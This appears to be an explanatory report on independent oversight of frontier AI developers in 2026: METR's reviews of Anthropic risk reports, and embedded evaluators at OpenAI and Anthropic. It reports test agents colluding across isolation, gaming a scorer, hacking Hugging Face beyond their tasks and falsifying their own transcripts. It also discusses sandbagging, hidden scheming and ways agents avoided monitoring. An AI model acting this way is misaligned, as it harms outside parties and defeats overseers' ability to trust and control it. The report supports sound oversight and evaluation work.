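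*FlashProve-Next* (2026) is a design for commercial services in which the developer fixes the weights when it publishes the model but keeps them hidden. The design needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or almost 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size, which is a modest expense for a large company.

Anyone relying on these proofs has to trust the cryptography and the software that checks it. The proofs also don't show that the committed weights are the ones the auditor tested. To establish that, the auditor has to obtain the commitment before the audit and demand proofs for a sample of the answers it received during testing. The proofs don't cover classifiers or system prompts unless the developer includes them in the statement it proves. A backdoor in the audited weights will also be in the deployed model, and the proofs will still be valid.

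### When a change requires a new audit

A hash comparison fails after any change to the weights, however harmless, and an equality test with enough samples will detect trivial differences. Developers update their products constantly, so auditors also need a rule for which changes require new tests.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that what a developer must do after an update should depend on what changed. The developer would have to repeat the full evaluation if the update changed capability scores or refusals by more than a set amount, or added a dangerous capability. If the model's answers to a large set of reference prompts drifted past a threshold, the developer would have to update its documents. It would also have to log every change to a system prompt, classifier, tool or routing rule within a fixed period. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as examples, and acknowledge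 that a developer could tune its model to the reference prompts while its behaviour changed elsewhere. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones.

The proposal works well for changes whose effects somebody measures, but less well for a new tool, which may increase a model's abilities only on tasks outside the standard tests. Heron's developer would have had to log the web browser it added in August, but would have had to repeat the evaluation only if somebody had tested what Heron could do with it.

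## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A hash or a proof can show which model a company is running, but not whether the company has judged that model's risks correctly. Anthropic explains its judgement in its risk reports, and the nonprofit METR reviewed several of them in whole or in part during 2026. In March, for example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In October and November, METR reviewed parts of the August risk report, both times reading material that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

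### A sound conclusion with weak evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included an internal survey about the use of Opus 4.6. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a hypothetical survey of 20 people, one miscounted answer would change the result by five percentage points.

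METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how AI could contribute to the danger even before full automation, by greatly speeding up AI research while people still did part of the work.

Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate but would have misled readers about the strength of Anthropic's argument. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also relied substantially on evidence it did not publish, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

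### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

The 186-page August report describes the dangers of misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons as of 15 July 2026. Its section on misalignment mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily and that the company considered it noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks.

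A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or has tendencies that its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. SiliconANGLE attributes the change to recent incidents in which three Anthropic models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

Anthropic built its case on eight claims, most of which concern what the models can do, what they are inclined to do, and what would stop them:

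- **Ability.** The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- **Inclination.** The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm. Severe misalignment that it hasn't found is very unlikely if it would affect a model's behaviour everywhere, and should do little harm if it appears only in certain contexts.
- **Protection.** Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. They are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from misalignment that is both undiscovered and pervasive.

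The remaining two claims are that Anthropic has considered the threats well enough and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that undiscovered, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, because Anthropic has the least confidence in its safeguards against this problem. Anthropic gives four reasons for the claim: its earlier models had not turned out this way, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial was somewhat reassuring, the methods used to train these models were somewhat unlikely to cause the problem, and its tests of the models had not found it. No single reason establishes that the problem is very unlikely, so the conclusion depends on how well the four combine.

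An example with invented figures shows how much the tests' ability to detect misalignment matters. Suppose experience with earlier models suggests a 10 per cent chance of severe hidden misalignment, and the tests would detect it four times out of five and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. But if the model often recognises that it is being tested, and the tests would detect the problem only one time in five, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. Anthropic lists more widespread evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument, as well as the possibility that abilities or inclinations change suddenly as models grow. It also included Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is not an independent reviewer.

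### Why METR tended to agree

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic engaged them before announcing broader access for independent evaluators, so they did not have that access.

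The best guess of METR's reviewers was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July. They based this mostly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Weighing the evidence this way makes sense because an evaluator can see a model repeatedly fail at a long and difficult task despite serious efforts to help it succeed, but has to infer the model's inclinations from behaviour that may be different in tests. Capability tests have a similar weakness, since a model can sandbag, but a model with limited abilities would probably find it harder to keep up a consistent deception.

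However, a judgement that depends on models' limited abilities goes out of date quickly. The review appeared on 20 October, three months after the date the report describes, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Readers needed evidence about these newer models to know whether the risk was still low. A moderate improvement in ability would have mattered less if METR had agreed mainly because of safeguards and alignment training.

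### What the withheld examples changed

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about this monitoring, which is one of the main safeguards.

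The public version did contain some embarrassing material, including a case of agents that operated without monitoring or restrictions and had access to sensitive resources (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). But readers who know a passage is missing usually can't tell whether it would make the company look better or worse. METR told readers that the missing examples made the monitoring look worse, which is useful to know and would barely help someone trying to evade the monitoring.

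The weaker monitoring did not overturn METR's conclusion about July, because that conclusion depended mostly on what the models couldn't do. Weaker monitoring is a bigger problem for later models, because monitoring matters more once a model can do serious damage.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after the company's comments and kept all its conclusions. Readers could therefore see the full review, but not the examples behind METR's view of the monitoring.

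### How fast Anthropic's research was accelerating

METR studied automated research in much more depth. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and did about 15 interviews with staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

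Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the internal data it received from Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems making better versions of themselves.) The data covered the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

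METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

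| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

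A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure it got when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a measurement error, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

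The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz points out that someone with only the public models could argue that there was a single jump when the first Mythos model appeared and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Including newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

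METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge how far the trend might continue.

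This was one of many redactions. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

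### Less than two, or roughly two

The size of the speed-up mattered because Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for it. The August report, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, describes the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", though it was less confident of this than before.

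Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

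METR was right about the wording. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and two to matter. Readers of the public version would have thought that Anthropic was safely below the threshold, when the private version showed that the company might already have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

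Even with complete data, people could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast. This would cross the threshold if it refers to the whole speed-up, but not if it refers only to AI's share. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

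On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, which a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on its observations of current ones. Its policy applies if the acceleration is either observed or expected, so the company could accept that the threshold applied without agreeing that its July models had crossed it.

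### How the Frontier Risk Report differed

METR started its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from an argument the company had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR chose the question itself and studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing about or permitting it.

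Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR ran its own tests and used system cards and other public sources. It considered whether agents had the means to do harm, a motive to do it, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down.

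| | October review | November assessment | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One section of Anthropic's report | Pace of AI research at Anthropic | Agents used inside four companies |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal report | Internal data and interviews | METR's own tests, company information and public sources |
| The company's rights | Veto or redact the review | Redact non-public information | Withdraw silently; redact or anonymise its own information |
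| Effect on the text | No redactions | Most of the most informative evidence removed | Some supporting details removed |

The companies did not have the right to approve the Frontier Risk Report, but the process still gave them a lot of influence over it. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could publish. A company could withdraw without METR telling anyone if it had not yet approved any of that information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

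METR openly described the compromises it made to protect its working relationships with the companies. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the omissions may not have affected them. But a customer would learn very little from the report about which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

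### Judging a conclusion without seeing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes a standard for publishing this kind of work. Outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but as far as possible they should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would let them reach their own view and see which evaluators are competent. Cotra wrote this in a personal capacity, about six weeks before METR's November assessment.

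The November assessment falls well short of this standard because METR states that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers who believe METR reported honestly can still wonder whether another team would have interpreted the same data differently. METR's published uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times helps, but readers can't check whether it is wide enough.

An endorsement is stronger evidence the more often the reviewer would have objected to a bad argument. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a company's claim of low risk is correct. A reviewer with access to the private evidence endorses 90 per cent of correct claims and 30 per cent of incorrect ones. After an endorsement, the reader should be about 92 per cent confident. If the reviewer is anxious to keep its access and endorses 60 per cent of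 incorrect claims instead, the reader should be about 86 per cent confident. If it endorses correct and incorrect claims equally often, its endorsement provides no evidence and the reader should stay at 80 per cent.

If a company can veto a review, readers can't learn anything from the absence of one, because the company may have blocked an unfavourable review. A published endorsement still means as much as it would have without the veto, as long as the reviewer writes the same review either way. The veto also does harm if the reviewer softens its criticism to avoid being blocked.

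The writer SE Gyges doubts that METR would object often enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

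Gyges wrote this in September, before METR reviewed the August report. In those reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence on misalignment, its monitoring and its wording about the threshold, which is some evidence against the worry about independence. The criticisms are easier to believe than the endorsements, because METR had reasons to stay on good terms with the company. The worry about staffing is harder to dismiss, because fewer than three full-time people had to assess the pace of research across a whole company.

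The private version of the August report was less reassuring than the public one on both monitoring and the speed of research. Two examples from one company don't establish a rule, and reviewers are more likely to mention a difference when it is unfavourable. Still, readers of a redacted risk report have some reason to be less confident than the published text alone would justify, unless a reviewer who has seen the unredacted version says otherwise.

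Anthropic's reason for the November redactions deserves some weight. If the data showed how to speed up AI research, publishing it could help other developers move faster too, which would increase the risk the assessment was about. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage, and readers cannot tell how much of the redacted evidence would have helped a competitor. A second evaluator could examine the same material under the same confidentiality terms and publish its own estimate. Readers would still not see the data, but they would learn whether other experts shared METR's interpretation. Mowshowitz goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

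## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR had staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to measure how fast the company's research was accelerating. OpenAI had let METR in slightly earlier, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face in July. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the agents did this autonomously during safety testing.

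Embedded assessors, also called embedded evaluators, are outsiders who work on a developer's premises and in its systems. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to bring them in. Since then, the main disagreements have been over how much the assessors may see and how much of it they may publish.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work. Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

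OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified software flaw. It had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and these agents looked for a way to trick the automated scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

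The agents also tried to falsify the transcripts of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale. Transcripts are often the main evidence of what an agent did, so an auditor who suspects falsification needs to compare them with a second record that the agent could not reach, such as server logs.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They went back twice, first to ask how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them, and then to work with a more complete set of transcripts. The extra time let them correct at least one mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of a large project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

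Six days was still very little time for about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Even if all three investigators had worked all six days, each would have had to read about 70 a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

The investigation covered seven agreed questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among its main points that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication,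 and their task did not include checking it. They therefore confirmed much of what the agents did, but not OpenAI's account of its response.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They state at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

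In addition to the redactions, the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They disclose that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again and that this affected some of their decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require it after severe incidents.

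METR also wants investigators to have more access than this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks they should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. To find out what caused the behaviour, a developer could train a model without some of that data and see whether the behaviour disappears. This would take much longer than six days, and METR thinks narrower first investigations are also useful for giving the public basic facts quickly. The August report came out less than seven weeks after the attack.

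### What a test of the finished model can miss

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo gives three reasons why such tests are insufficient. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. Many risks depend on how the company monitors and controls a model, which testing the model alone doesn't measure. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

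The incident fits the first two reasons well. One of the models involved was internal, so outsiders testing only finished products would not yet have seen it. Another was GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an outside assessment of Sol dated 26 June, less than two weeks before OpenAI started the ExploitGym runs. But the attack also depended on how OpenAI ran the model, with tens of thousands of agents, some impossible tasks and isolation that failed.

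Apollo's phrase "could not have caught" may still be slightly too strong. An evaluator who gave a large group of agents impossible tasks might have found that they were willing to cheat together. But the evaluator would not have found the gap in OpenAI's isolation, because it was in the company's systems, not the model.

Apollo Research also expects that intermediate training checkpoints could reveal scheming that the final model hides. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. To escape detection, it must hide its actions well and also keep its reasoning from giving it away. Earlier in training, it might already have the goal but lack one of these skills. Apollo acknowledges that the value of checking earlier checkpoints depends on whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and that some scheming might be undetectable throughout. The Hugging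 Face attack is weak evidence on this question because many of the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning.

In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organisation sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that keep it or its successors aligned and under control:

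1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while staff were using it internally.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a model made three independent attempts at subversion. If monitors catch 90 per cent of attempts, they have a 0.1 per cent chance of missing all three. If they catch only 20 per cent, the chance is about 51 per cent, and a clean record would be weak evidence that the model had made no attempts. To check either claim, an assessor needs the company's monitoring records and permission to test the monitors, neither of which comes with access to a finished model.

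Some assessments can run independently of the release schedule. METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered agents inside four companies, as an assessment of whole companies that it could repeat at regular intervals.

### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment on 12 September. Both pledges were part of a wider call to control the pace of AI development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the promised access as covering training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

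Both companies also made promises about publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be free to release their main findings unedited. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI took a similar position within days. On 22 September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published seven principles for outside assessments, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay is sensible for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company misjudged a risk, because it would mostly protect the company's reputation.

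On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
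2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
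4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would survive a bad report.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The letter cites AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions for evaluators, as an example of how to make such terms uniform. Its links identify METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, SecureBio and Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) as early users. A common standard would help readers compare reports, since they could check which conditions each evaluator lacked.

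The condition on funding is hard to meet. Even METR, which refuses payment for its risk assessments, relies on the companies for free access and tokens. A nonprofit that had to pay $400,000 for computing in one six-day investigation would do fewer such investigations.

### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on what an assessment needs, the assessors may get access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk with researchers. The four organisations have very different tasks.

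According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate the four claims about subversion. If all six work full time, they will put in almost four times as much work as METR did in its study of research at Anthropic. For the first stage, OpenAI said it would provide selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data and records from its monitors.

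Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affected its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns from employees, which it may publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited the conclusions.

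The rule has some merit, because an employee can misremember or know only part of a story. But it gives OpenAI control over facts that exist mainly in people's memories, such as what a manager said when someone raised a concern. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal reduces the harm, because a report with many refusals would make OpenAI look bad.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful results.) METR will set its own priorities within that run. It can sample answers from checkpoints saved at different points in training and read training, testing and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on an assessment of the company's monitors.

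Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum describes as supplementing a developer's team than to an independent check on the developer's claims.

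Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment, beginning in early December, of whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's employees, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access, and Transluce will report which requests the company approved and declined.

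Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

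The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model deceived its users while a released model did not, the board committee would learn this but the public would not. In August, METR was able to write about the Hugging Face attack, which involved one of these internal models, but it could not have done so under Transluce's terms.

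The table compares the Apollo and Transluce terms with the forum's five conditions.

| Forum's condition | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Writes its own reports; OpenAI can't redact a finding merely for being unfavourable | Has editorial control, with limits on what it can publish; takes no payment; OpenAI approves its staff |
| Several organisations and areas of expertise | One of four, focused on subversion | One of four, focused on the quality of OpenAI's tests |
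| Transparency | Can publish its terms and limits; OpenAI can remove confidential evidence; employees' statements need attestation or independent proof | Can publish its terms and refused requests; OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models; full findings go to a board committee |
| Protection from retaliation | Can criticise limits on its work in public | Can take disputes to a board committee; published terms include no promise about lawsuits or future funding |
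| Access like that of senior employees | Selected models and records; approved employees | Selected models and tests; Transluce says this is not employee-level access |

OpenAI comes closest to meeting the condition on using several organisations and is furthest from meeting the one on access. The forum would allow redactions for five specific purposes, while Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an assessor learns inside a company is non-public, so in principle this clause could cover most of the evidence. Transluce can at least say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

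### Anthropic, Faculty and the right to publish

In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to the headline of a report in The Next Web, Anthropic is paying Faculty and admits that this is not how evaluation should work.

A fixed fee would meet the forum's first condition, which rules out payment that depends on the findings. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid annoying the client. An outsider judging Faculty's independence would also need to know what other business its parent company, Accenture, does with Anthropic, because that business could matter much more to Accenture than a small evaluation contract.

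Stan's article summarises a Reuters investigation published on 13 October. Two people who knew about the companies' talks with evaluators told Reuters that until at least 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication. Both worried that assessors might reveal trade secrets or carry them to a rival. The parties discussed having company staff watch the assessors and banning assessors from working at two companies at once. One of the sources said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

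Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its work. Evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but Anthropic kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied seeking a right of approval over entire reports. According to the company, what it normally cuts is confidential detail, and evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts.

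Anthropic's distinction doesn't fully match its practice. METR had worked with the company for years, yet Anthropic held a veto over the METR review of its evidence on misalignment that appeared a week after the Reuters report. Anthropic did not use the veto. The right to approve a new firm's report is much stronger than the right to remove a trade secret from it. The approval right also seems to conflict with Amodei's statement that evaluators should publish their main findings without the company's edits.

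The companies' concern about trade secrets is reasonable. A ban on working at two companies would reduce the risk, but there are few qualified evaluators, and each could compare fewer companies. A waiting period between assignments would have smaller drawbacks, and OpenAI's November announcement includes a section on cooling-off periods.

### How far this is from employee-level access

Critics objected that OpenAI's pilots were not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

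Access to Slack would help assessors find problems they wouldn't otherwise know to ask about. After an incident, staff messages might show who noticed it first, how long the response took and whether anyone had already warned about the weakness. The company's formal records could leave this out.

The rules on conversations create a similar difficulty. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team can talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an employee who wants to report a problem privately would have to let the company know first, which is likely to deter those with the most unwelcome information.

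Employees may also have become more reluctant to talk to outside assessors. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work openly with outside organisations. The letter gives only the researchers' side. If they are right about the effect, better access rules alone would not solve the problem. The forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them.

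OpenAI says in its defence that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. There are good practical reasons to start small, since deep access carries security risks that neither side has much experience in managing. Access can also grow, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it more data each time.

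A limited exercise can also produce useful findings. OpenAI's announcement mentions that METR had recently stress-tested its monitors. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes the three-week exercise, in which two researchers, from METR and Redwood, had deep access to the company's systems. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs when the exercise began, which testing the finished models from outside would not have revealed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) states that the company now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

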